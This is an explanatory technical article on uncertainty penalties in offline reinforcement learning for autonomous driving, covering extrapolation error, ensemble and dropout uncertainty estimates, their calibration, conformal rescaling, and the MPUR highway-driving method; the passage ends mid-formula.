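# Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

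## Why driving policies learned from recorded data fail outside it

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of recordings, without new trial and error during training. For autonomous driving, the recordings are traffic logs of what the car's sensors registered, what the driver did, and what happened next. Training on logs means the program does not have to learn by making mistakes on a public road or in a simulator. However, standard training methods steer the program towards manoeuvres about which the logs contain no evidence. One remedy is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers a manoeuvre's score in proportion to the estimated uncertainty about its result.

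### The vocabulary, with one car following another

A car is driving in dense motorway traffic, 25 metres behind another car. The state describes the situation at one moment: the car's own speed, the gap, the speed of the car ahead, and the positions of neighbouring cars. The action is the next command to the vehicle, such as gentle braking or a small turn of the wheel. The reward is a number assigned after each action to measure how well that moment went. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps the state to an action.

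Real systems have the same parts, but with more numbers. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses a public dataset of traffic recordings from the self-driving company Waymo. The state covers the 15 nearest road users, 50 points along the lane centres, the traffic light and the intended route. An action consists of a steering angle and an acceleration between −10 and 8 metres per second squared. The reward adds points for speed along the route and deducts them for harsh movements and whenever the car is less than 2.5 seconds from hitting the vehicle in front.

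Training aims to maximize the sum of all future rewards, because a policy that maximized only the immediate reward would drive badly. For example, closing up on the car ahead brings progress now but trouble later. The sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Guillen-Perez set γ to 0.95 with ten steps per second, so a reward two seconds away counts for about 36 per cent of an immediate one.

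A critic is a network that estimates this sum for a given action in a given state, assuming the policy drives from then on. Its output is the Q-value, written Q(s, a). A dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state. For "brake gently now", the critic outputs one number for everything that follows, while the dynamics model outputs the gap and the speeds a tenth of a second later. Feeding the dynamics model its own predictions, step after step, produces a rollout.

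### Imitation, online learning and offline learning

The simplest way to learn a policy is imitation learning, whose basic form is called behaviour cloning. The designer trains the network to output the action that the human driver took in each recorded state. This requires recordings of good driving but no reward.

A cloned policy fails because small errors build up. Suppose it brakes slightly later than the human drivers did. The gap to the car ahead shrinks by a metre, which puts the car in a state that is slightly rarer in the recordings. The network's output is slightly worse there, so the gap shrinks again. After several seconds the car is at a distance that no driver in the data ever kept, and the recordings contain no example of how to recover. This is called distribution shift, which means that the states and actions the policy meets in use differ from those it learned from. States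 and actions that are rare or absent in the data are called out of distribution.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the standard bound on a cloned policy's errors. If the policy errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, its expected number of errors over H steps can grow as H²ε, because it may leave those states at any step and then keep erring until the end. The growth would be only Hε if an expert could also label the states that the policy itself reaches. For an error probability of 0.001 and a drive of 90 steps, H²ε is about 8 errors and Hε is 0.09.

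Researchers disagree about how much of this is inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning with a suitable training loss need not get worse with H, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies is not too complex. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, replied that such results require copying the expert more precisely than is possible when actions are continuous, as steering and acceleration are. The error of a smooth, deterministic policy can then grow exponentially with H, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. Their theorem also covers offline reinforcement learning on expert data alone; it does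 not apply when the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out. This result looks more relevant to driving, but it concerns constructed worst cases and does not establish how often traffic resembles them.

An open-loop test does not reveal this build-up of errors, because it compares the policy's output with recorded actions only in states the human driver reached. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this difference in states as one reason the two kinds of test disagree. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a benchmark of 28 kinds of safety-critical event on which better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to higher success rates. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, against 81 per cent for a planner built from hand-written rules.

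In online reinforcement learning, the policy drives and learns from the rewards it collects. Its own errors lead it into states that it can then learn to recover from. Because those errors include crashes, the training has to take place in simulators rather than on the road. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, point out that photorealistic simulation takes a lot of computing, which must be repeated every time the reward is adjusted. A policy can also learn habits that work only against simulated drivers.

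Like imitation learning, offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings, but it also uses a reward for each moment, which a program can compute from the log afterwards. The driving need not be good, because a policy can also learn from a recorded collision with a low reward. Noguchi and Yamamoto built their dataset from noisy and even random driving in a simulator so that it would contain failures.

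Guillen-Perez compared imitation with offline reinforcement learning, training both on the same data with the same network design and testing them in closed loop on 1,000 unseen traffic scenes. The best imitation policy succeeded in 17.3 per cent of scenes and collided in 31.1 per cent, while the offline reinforcement learning policy succeeded in 54.4 per cent and collided in 4.1 per cent. The latter was trained with Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the critic's values for actions outside the data. The result therefore supports offline reinforcement learning with a guard against unrecorded actions, but not necessarily without one.

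### How maximising a learned score finds its errors

A critic trained on recorded driving fits its value estimates to the state-action pairs in the recordings, and nothing in the training corrects its estimates for other pairs. If the recordings contain no example of accelerating hard towards a braking car, the critic's estimate for that action comes from weights fitted to other cases and may be too high or too low. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error.

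Training moves the policy towards whichever action the critic scores highest, so it favours actions whose value the critic overestimates. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 5, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1, and with a hundred such actions it will average about 10. The same errors would do limited harm if the policy chose among actions at random, because the estimates are right on average.

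In a smaller example with invented numbers, the car ahead has just begun to slow down, and the policy has three options.

| Action | Times recorded | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off the accelerator | 4,000 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Brake gently | 900 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Accelerate hard | 0 | −20.0 | 9.5 |

The critic's estimates for the two recorded actions are nearly right and in the correct order. But its highest estimate, 9.5, is for accelerating, so the policy drives into the car ahead. In online learning, the simulated car would crash, the crash would enter the data, and the estimate would fall. Offline, as Fujimoto and colleagues stress, no new data arrive, so the error stays.

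It also spreads. The critic learns through the Bellman update, which builds the value of an action from the reward that followed it and the critic's own estimate for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′ all come from the recording, but the next action, π(s′), is the one the current policy would take in s′, whatever the human driver did there. An action absent from the data enters the target through π(s′).

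Suppose that one moment before reaching s′, the state in the table, the driver eased off and received a reward of 1. With γ at 0.95, the target for this ordinary, well-recorded action becomes 1 + 0.95 × 9.5, or about 10.0. A policy that then accelerated hard in s′ would actually get a return of 1 + 0.95 × (−20), which is −18. The next update carries the inflated value back another moment, and the inflated value also pushes the policy further towards s′. *SMAC* (2026) also describes this loop.

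Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this effect can be using a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents at the same time on identical data, which only one of them collected. The other agent did much worse in every trial. When they gave it a million steps from an expert instead, it soon drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves in which performance rises and then collapses as training continues, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse.

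A dynamics model does not solve the problem by itself. It lets the policy try hard acceleration in predicted traffic, but the model has no data about that manoeuvre either. If it wrongly predicts that the car ahead will speed up out of the way, the policy earns reward for what would have been a collision, and training reinforces the manoeuvre. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that short rollouts cause another problem. Designers keep rollouts short to limit the build-up of prediction errors, but the critic must then estimate the value of the last state, and training may never update its estimate for that state.

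### Subtracting the uncertainty

Hard acceleration in the table has a high estimate but no data to support it. This lack of data creates epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness, such as whether the driver ahead will brake in the next second, and more data doesn't reduce it. The boundary between the two depends on the model, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out. Braking may appear random if a network's input includes only the nearest car, but quite predictable if it also includes the car in front of that one.

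*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data shrinks epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although textbooks usually say simply that more data would shrink it. In Young's example, all recordings come from one situation, and the outcome in a second situation depends on a hidden fact that has no effect on what is recorded in the first. Any number of further recordings from the first situation would leave the uncertainty about that outcome unchanged, while a single observation from the second would remove it.

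Edge cases are rare driving situations that the training data cover barely or not at all, such as a load coming loose from the lorry ahead. Young's bounds imply that if a situation makes up one in ten million recorded moments, a dataset of a million moments barely helps with it. Common elements can also form a rare combination. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) observe in *Beyond Policy Support* that a planned path may be common in the logs but rare in combination with what the surrounding vehicles did. For example, closing to ten metres behind a car is much less common when that car is braking than when it is pulling away.

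The penalised objective, in its simplest form, replaces the estimated reward of an action with

estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

where the penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of uncertainty cancels. The estimate can be the reward of a single step or, as in the table, the critic's figure for the whole future. Work on highway recordings in 2019 wrote the same idea as an uncertainty cost for the policy to minimise. Selim and colleagues use it in current form, for a planner that they also tested on a real truck: they train several critics and take the average of their values minus a multiple of the spread. Such an ensemble is one common source of the uncertainty figure, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, is another.

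Suppose the uncertainties in the example are 0.2 for easing off, 0.5 for gentle braking and 6.0 for hard acceleration. With λ = 1, the scores become 6.9, 7.3 and 3.5, and the policy chooses the best action, gentle braking. It does so only when λ is between about 0.31 and 2.33. Below that range, the policy still accelerates hard. Above it, the policy eases off because drivers did that most often and its uncertainty is lowest, even though gentle braking is worth more.

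All of this depends on the uncertainty estimate of 6.0 for hard acceleration. If the estimate were 1.0, the policy would accelerate for any λ below 3 and ease off for any λ above it, and no value of λ would make it brake.

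## How a neural network's uncertainty is estimated and how accurate the estimate is

An ordinary neural network outputs a prediction without any measure of how reliable it is. If a dynamics model predicts a gap of 22 metres one second from now, the output looks the same whether the recordings contain ten thousand similar moments or none. To get an uncertainty figure like the 6.0 for hard acceleration, designers have to add something to the network or its training, usually dropout at prediction time, an ensemble, a variance output or random prior functions.

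### Four estimators

Dropout is originally a training technique. At each training step, the program switches off a random share of the network's units, say one in ten, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are back on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. The program runs the same input through the network T times, with different units missing each time, and gets T slightly different outputs y₁ to y_T. Their average is the prediction, and the estimated variance is

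1/τ + (1/T) Σ yₜ² − (average)²

The constant 1/τ allows for noise in the data and is the same for every input. The rest is the ordinary variance of the T outputs.

This method, known as Monte Carlo dropout, works on any network that already uses dropout, and the T passes can run in parallel to save time. Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and had it predict values far beyond the last measurement. The prediction was nonsense with dropout on or off, but only the wide spread with dropout on showed that it was unreliable.

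The spread of dropout predictions does not shrink with more data as epistemic uncertainty should. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved that a dataset and a thousand copies of it give the same dropout distribution, because the best-fitting weights are the same and the designer fixes the dropout rate in advance. They call the example somewhat contrived. Later variants learn the dropout rate from the data, but with no guarantee of how quickly the estimate improves.

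An ensemble's uncertainty estimate is the spread of its networks' predictions. In a bootstrap ensemble, each network starts from its own random weights and trains on its own sample of the recordings, drawn with replacement, so some moments appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear at all. The networks' predictions end up close together where data are plentiful, but can differ widely where there are no data to constrain them. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented ensembles as a simple alternative to the Bayesian methods of the time.

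An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as one network, so designers often let the members share most of their layers. A more basic weakness is that nothing forces the members' predictions to differ where data are missing. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. Every resampled dataset then contains only zero rewards, so all members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. Similarly, networks that predict the penalty for crashing could all learn to predict zero everywhere if their training recordings contain no crashes.

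A variance output needs only one network. Besides the mean μ, the network outputs a variance σ² for each input, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the value y that actually followed. Up to a constant, this is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A variance that is too small makes the second term very large when the prediction is wrong, and one that is too large raises the first term. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar inputs. Predicting the variance adds negligible computation, but the output mainly measures randomness in the data. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, the uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks towards zero, while the outcomes stay split between heads and tails. A penalty on unrecorded actions should be based on the equivalent of the uncertainty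 about the bias, but a variance output learns the spread of the outcomes. Far from the data, the variance is also an extrapolation that training has not corrected.

Osband and colleagues proposed random prior functions for ensembles whose members agree even where the data don't support agreement. Each member k adds the output of a trained network fₖ to that of a second network pₖ, whose random weights stay fixed, so its prediction is fₖ(x) + pₖ(x). On recorded inputs, fₖ learns to compensate for pₖ, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't force fₖ to compensate, and the differences among the random networks show up as disagreement. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over model parameters given the data. No such proof exists for deep networks, and the size of the disagreement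 far from the data depends on which random networks the designer chose. The method needs the same resources as an ordinary ensemble, plus one untrained network per member.

Results are mixed. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant in which networks learn to copy random networks, and the copying error serves as the uncertainty. A penalty based on this error worked well for balancing a simulated pole, but on Atari games, where the input is an image, the penalised policies did worse than plain imitation of the data. They also point out that tuning the penalty weight cannot fix an uncertainty estimate that happens to be too low somewhere. If the weight is small, the policy still chooses actions whose rewards are overestimated, and if it is large, the policy is driven towards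 the place where the uncertainty is underestimated.

### Splitting the total variance

Designers often combine an ensemble with variance outputs, so that each member predicts a whole normal distribution. The total variance then splits into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Let member i of N predict the mean μᵢ and the variance σᵢ². Now pick a member at random and draw a value y from its distribution. The average of y is μ̄, the mean of all the μᵢ. The average of y² under member i is σᵢ² + μᵢ², because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Averaging over the members and subtracting μ̄² gives

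total variance = (1/N) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄²

= (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + [(1/N) Σ μᵢ² − μ̄²]

The term before the bracket is the aleatoric uncertainty, the average noise that the members predict. The bracket is the epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the members' means, or ensemble disagreement.

Suppose two networks predict the next gap to the car ahead. One predicts a mean of 20 metres and the other 24, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average of the two variances, which is 4. The epistemic part is the variance of the two means, which is also 4 because each mean is 2 metres from their average of 22. The total variance is 8, a standard deviation of about 2.8 metres. Two networks that both predicted a mean of 22 metres with a variance of 8 would have the same total but no epistemic part. A penalty on the total would be the same for both pairs, while a penalty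 on disagreement would apply only to the first.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are only as accurate as the networks' predictions. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard simulated test environments are deterministic, so all of the error is epistemic. A network trained in such an environment still predicts a variance above zero, because the variance output includes the network's own errors, which the formula then counts as aleatoric.

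### Ranking errors and stating their size

An uncertainty estimate should be higher for less reliable predictions, and it should indicate the likely size of the errors. Suppose a dynamics model's errors in three situations are 1, 2 and 5 metres, and the estimated standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 metres. These estimates rank the predictions correctly but are too small by a factor of ten.

Researchers usually measure ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. To check size, they measure coverage, the share of true values that fall within a given distance of the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, an estimate is calibrated when 68 per cent of true values lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95 per cent within two.

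If every estimate is too small by the same factor, a larger penalty weight λ can make up for it. If all three uncertainties in the car-following example were ten times smaller, the range of λ that leads to gentle braking would be ten times higher, at about 3.1 to 23.3. The designer would still have to find that range, which is hard without test drives. A factor that differs between actions does more damage, and ranking the actions correctly by uncertainty is not enough to prevent it. If the estimate for hard acceleration were 1.0 instead of 6.0, the three actions would still be in the right order, but no λ could make up for the error.

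Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison of the uncertainty measures then in use, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ensembles of dynamics models on recordings of two simulated bodies, a running "half-cheetah" and a one-legged hopper, and compared six measures with the true prediction errors. The first test used recordings made by other policies. For a second, harder test, they trained policies inside the learned model without a penalty, picked those whose return the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. This produces the kind of data a penalty is meant to guard against. The rank correlations were as follows.

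| Measure | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Total variance of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest distance between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest variance predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
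| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the others | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The total standard deviation, the square root of the sum derived above, ranked errors best or close to best throughout. The largest predicted variance, which is meant to measure randomness, did nearly as well, probably because in a deterministic simulator it reflects the network's own mistakes. For the half-cheetah, every measure got worse once the policies had learned to exploit the model. For all the measures that worked, the linear correlations, which depend on size as well as order, were lower than the rank correlations. With exploiting policies, the linear correlations for the total standard deviation were 0.52 and 0.55.

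Lu and colleagues also found that the total standard deviation identified the predictions with the largest errors better than it identified the inputs furthest from any recording, so uncertainty is not the same as distance from the data. The networks in an ensemble can make similar and accurate predictions for an unfamiliar input, which lets a policy go somewhat beyond the recordings.

Ensembles can also overestimate their errors. Benechehab and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones. On the hopper, the ensemble's one-step distributions were too wide. The researchers suggest that each member's variance was already about right, and that adding the disagreement between members made the total too large. Policies trained with the single network, which was better calibrated, scored 67 and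 71 on two datasets, compared with 14 and 29 for the ensemble, but the two models scored about the same on a dataset of random movements. These gaps are uncertain because each score comes from only three training runs, but they suggest that the policy depends on the size of the uncertainty estimates as well as their ranking.

### The Robotic World Model test

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) of ETH Zurich trained a dynamics model of a real four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, on walking recorded at 50 time steps per second. The model's five output heads each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. Disagreement among the means lowers the reward, as in the earlier method MOPO. Li and colleagues plotted one rollout and reported that the disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", but gave no correlation.

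In November, Singh (2026, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*) measured the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate using the team's released model and data. Singh cut the data, ten 20-second walks, into 20 separate stretches of 400 steps. The model received the true states for the first 32 steps of each stretch, then ran on its own predictions.

The disagreement ranked errors well over the first 100 predicted steps, or two seconds, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Errors and disagreement both tend to grow during a rollout, so the step count alone would also correlate somewhat with the error. However, the disagreement ranked errors better than a step counter at every horizon of eight steps or more. In a test on 70 shorter stretches, it also ranked errors better than the size of the predicted movement, another signal that needs no extra computation. The planned version of that comparison, over whole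 368-step rollouts, was inconclusive.

The predicted standard deviations were far too small. Over 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent of the true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, where 68 per cent should have. Even at a single step, with the true state as input, only 16 per cent did. The standard deviations would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368 steps to reach 68 per cent.

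Much of the growth in that factor comes from how the released code runs a rollout. After each step, it averages the five heads' predictions and gives that average to all five as the next input, so their differences don't accumulate. Suppose two networks start from a gap of 25 metres, and one predicts that the gap shrinks by 0.1 metres per step and the other by 0.2. If each runs on its own predictions, after 50 steps they predict gaps of 20 and 15 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. If both restart from the average at every step, their predictions always differ by 0.1 metres, and the standard deviation stays at 0.05 metres. If the network that predicts 0.2 is right, the averaged prediction is off by 2.5 metres after 50 steps, which is 50 times the reported standard deviation.

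When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. The result also depends on using the same member throughout each rollout. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that drawing a new member at every step is not equivalent, because it breaks the dependence between successive steps. In the example, choosing randomly between the two networks at each step would give a standard deviation of only about 0.35 metres after 50 steps, because their differences would partly cancel out.

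Even with separate rollouts, coverage is less than half of what it should be. One reason is that the five heads share a trunk, the large recurrent network that summarises the recent past, so each member has 89 per cent of its parameters in common with the others. If the trunk drops a piece of information, such as brake lights in a driving model, all five heads lack it and make the same mistake without disagreeing. Singh also trained fully separate models. On walks not used in training, their coverage over 100 steps was 48 per cent, against 42 per cent for models with a shared trunk, though the separate models also had more parameters, which may explain some of the gain. No ensemble can reveal an error that all its members make because the type of network is unsuited to the task.

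The variance outputs had a different fault. Li and colleagues found that the predicted variance stayed low and took this as a sign that the robot's surroundings contain little randomness. Singh traced it to the loss. The code draws a random sample from the predicted normal distribution and takes its squared distance from the true value y, which on average is

(μ − y)² + σ²

This loss is lowest at σ = 0, whatever the mean and however noisy the data. At one step, the released model's error was 1,827 times its predicted standard deviation. On artificial data with known noise, the same loss gave estimates 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss gave estimates within 2 per cent of the true value on average. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that the same kind of loss removes uncertainty from value estimates. The fault did not affect the robot's penalty, which uses only disagreement, but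 a penalty on the total variance would have had almost no aleatoric part.

Singh tested only one robot, walking with one gait on flat ground, and used one small dataset. The released model's training data is not recorded, so the model may have been trained on the test walks. Singh trained no policy, so we don't know whether errors in the size of the estimate make the robot walk worse. Li and colleagues never claimed that their estimate was calibrated, and λ can correct for an estimate that is wrong by a constant factor. In Singh's reading, MOPO's penalty has to cover only the error of the next step. If so, the 16 per cent at one step is more relevant than the 4.6 per cent. Singh did not test the rollouts that the released code uses to train policies, which also follow one member each.

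Disagreement between networks may rank errors less well in models that work from camera images. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested three networks that predict what a simulated robot will see while pushing a block. The rank correlation between their disagreement and the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 at 15 steps. These figures compare predictions at the same step, so they are not directly comparable with Singh's 0.90, which pools all steps. When the floor became slippery, the errors nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change of lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent. The networks had learned to ignore how the block moved from one image to the next, which was the only evidence of the change in friction. A black-ice patch that looks like dry asphalt could cause the same failure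 in a driving model. The study covered only one task, and its networks had far less training than the published model they copied.

Two other studies of image-based models also found that disagreement is informative mainly close to the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation was 0.68 in situations like those of the task policy and 0.03 when the actions were random. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts of a widely used recurrent model drift towards situations that are common in the data. Disagreement is low there, even as the rollout moves further from what would really happen. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model, whose disagreement kept growing over 50 steps.

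### Rescaling the estimate with conformal prediction

If the spread is too large or too small, the designer can compare it with known errors and rescale it. Conformal prediction does this with a mathematical guarantee. The designer holds back n recorded cases from training, computes the trained network's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − δ, the threshold q is the error at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 99 cases and a target of 90 per cent, q is the 90th smallest error.

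If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its error is no larger than q is therefore at least 90 per cent, and at most 91 per cent if there are no ties. This holds for any distribution of errors and any network, although a poor network gets a large q. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Singh notes that for rollouts the cases should be whole episodes, because successive steps within an episode resemble each other.

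Singh applied this idea to the walking robot, with a separate multiplier for each horizon because the shortfall grows along the rollout. When the multipliers were fitted on nine walks and tested on the tenth, one-sigma coverage was within ten percentage points of 68 per cent at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage over 100 steps was only 84 per cent instead of 95, because very large errors were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. For models tested on walks they had not trained on, overall coverage was about right at 67 per cent, but the estimates were calibrated in only 72 of 180 individual checks.

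Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, builds a conformal threshold into offline reinforcement learning itself. The method trains several networks that estimate V(s), the value of being in a state, and holds back 20 per cent of the recorded transitions. For each of these it computes the Bellman residual

|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

which is the mismatch between the value before a step and the reward plus the discounted value after it. The threshold q comes from these residuals, and the uncertainty of a state is the spread of the value networks divided by q. Training then makes the value estimate more cautious where the result is high. A spread of 0.5 can be large in one task and small in another, and the division puts both on a common scale.

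The guarantee covers only the residuals of new transitions from the same dataset, not the spread. Upadhyay describes the division as a global rescaling that gives no guarantee for individual states. At any point in training, all states share the same q, so the rescaling does not change their ranking, and a state's spread that is much too small stays too small relative to the others. The rescaling can still be useful. Without it, the average score on four simulated walking and hopping tasks fell from 59.4 to 45.2, with about three quarters of the drop coming from one task. That comparison used a single training run per task.

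The guarantee also weakens once the policy leaves the recorded data. Suppose a designer calibrates a driving model to 90 per cent coverage on motorway recordings. In 99 per cent of the recorded moments the car keeps a normal distance, and coverage there is 90.8 per cent. In the other 1 per cent the gap is under ten metres and coverage is only 10 per cent, so the average is 90 per cent. If the trained policy follows more closely than the human drivers did and spends 20 per cent of its time at gaps under ten metres, average coverage drops to about 75 per cent, even though the network and the threshold have not changed. An optimised policy is likely to cause such a shift, because it moves towards whatever the networks overrate.

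There are two known ways to adapt the threshold, and Upadhyay leaves both for later work. An online version adjusts it after each new error, but offline training produces no new outcomes from which to compute an error. A weighted version counts each error on the held-back data in proportion to how much more often the policy visits that kind of situation than the recordings do, so in the example each error at a short gap would count 20 times. It can't handle hard acceleration towards a braking car, because the recordings in the earlier table contain no examples of it and so provide no error to weight.

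## An uncertainty cost for a policy trained on highway recordings

The spread between dropout passes is a differentiable function of the network's input, so a training program can calculate which small change to a steering command would reduce it. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun used this property in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019) to build a driving method called MPUR (model-predictive policy with uncertainty regularization), and introduced the term "uncertainty cost" to driving research. MPUR minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, so it adds the uncertainty where the earlier formula subtracted it.

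The MPUR paper cites two earlier uses of an uncertainty cost. In 2017, Kahn and colleagues used uncertainty about collisions to choose among a fixed set of actions for a flying drone. In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty when training policies for problems with few variables. MPUR applies the penalty to predicted images of a whole traffic scene, many steps ahead.

### The recordings and the driving cost

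The data come from NGSIM I-80, a public American dataset. Cameras on a 30-storey building filmed a six-lane stretch of Interstate 80 with an on-ramp in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recordings consist of three 15-minute segments from different times of day and cover both free-flowing and congested traffic. Tracking software extracted the paths of 5,596 vehicles, which gave about two million transitions from one state to the next.

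Cameras on a building can't record how a driver uses the pedals or steering wheel, so Henaff and colleagues calculated each action from the vehicle's path, as a change in speed and a change in direction. For each of the last 20 time steps, the state contains the car's position, its velocity and a 117-by-24-pixel image of its surroundings from above. Separate colour channels of the image show the lane markings, the neighbouring cars and the car itself.

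The driving cost has two parts, both calculated from the image. The proximity cost is high when another car is inside a safety zone, which is one lane wide and gets longer as the car goes faster. The lane cost is high when the car overlaps a lane marking. The total is

C = C_proximity + 0.2 × C_lane

so keeping clear of other cars counts five times as much as keeping within the lane.

### A dynamics model that keeps responding to actions

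The dynamics model predicts the next image, position and velocity from the recent states and an action. A deterministic model predicts poorly in dense traffic. If the driver in the next lane may cut in or stay in lane, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blend of the two outcomes, with a faint car in both places. Over a long rollout, the whole image blurs.

Henaff and colleagues gave the model an extra input, a latent variable z, which represents whatever the past and the action do not determine. During training, a second network takes the true next state as input and outputs a normal distribution from which the program draws z. The training loss is the squared prediction error plus a multiple of the divergence between this distribution and a standard normal distribution. The second term keeps the two distributions similar, because the true next state is unavailable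 in a rollout and the program must draw z from the standard normal. Different draws then give different futures, each with sharp images.

This design would be unsuitable for training a policy because the dynamics model can learn to ignore the steering command. The image is centred on the car, so when the car turns slightly left, everything else in the image shifts to the right. The second network receives the next image and can encode that shift in z. The dynamics model can then predict the turn from z without using the steering command. Canziani's notes from a 2020 lecture, *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)*, describe a test in which the model received the latent variables from one recording and the actions from others. The predicted turns mostly followed the latent variables.

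To remedy this, Henaff and colleagues used what they call z-dropout, drawing z at random from the standard normal distribution in some training steps, regardless of the next state. In those steps z contains no information about the turn, so the model can reduce its error only by using the action. The uncertainty estimate comes from ordinary dropout, which they applied separately at a rate of 0.1 in every layer. They trained the model for 200,000 updates without the latent variable and then for another 200,000 with it.

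### The objective and its gradient

Policy training starts from a recorded sequence of states. The policy outputs an action, the program draws a z, and the dynamics model predicts the next state, which goes back into the policy. After T steps the program adds up the costs. With ŝ for a predicted state, training looks for the policy weights that minimise

Σ [ C(ŝₜ₊ᵢ) + λ U(ŝₜ₊ᵢ) ], summed over i = 1 to T

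where U is the uncertainty cost and λ is the penalty weight, 0.5 in all the MPUR experiments. There is no critic, so costs after step T do not count.

Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so the program can work backwards from the cost at the last step, through each application of the dynamics model, to the policy's first action, while the dynamics model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the car slows by half a metre per second at the first step. At ten steps per second, the gap to the car ahead is about a metre larger 20 steps later, and the first action's gradient includes the effect of that extra metre on the cost. Similarly, if an action looks harmless now but leads to unfamiliar traffic two seconds later, the uncertainty at that later point contributes to the action's gradient. Success rates rose steeply as Henaff and colleagues lengthened the rollouts.

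They deliberately blocked the gradient of the proximity cost from passing through the size of the safety zone. The zone shrinks at low speed, so a policy can reduce this cost simply by slowing down. Without this block, trained policies sometimes slowed excessively and sped up only when another car came close.

To calculate U, the program feeds the same states, action and z through the dynamics model with K different dropout masks, each of which switches off a different random set of units. The covariance matrix of the K predictions has the variance of each output on its diagonal. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is

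U = Σⱼ Var(f₁(s, a, z)ⱼ, …, f_K(s, a, z)ⱼ)

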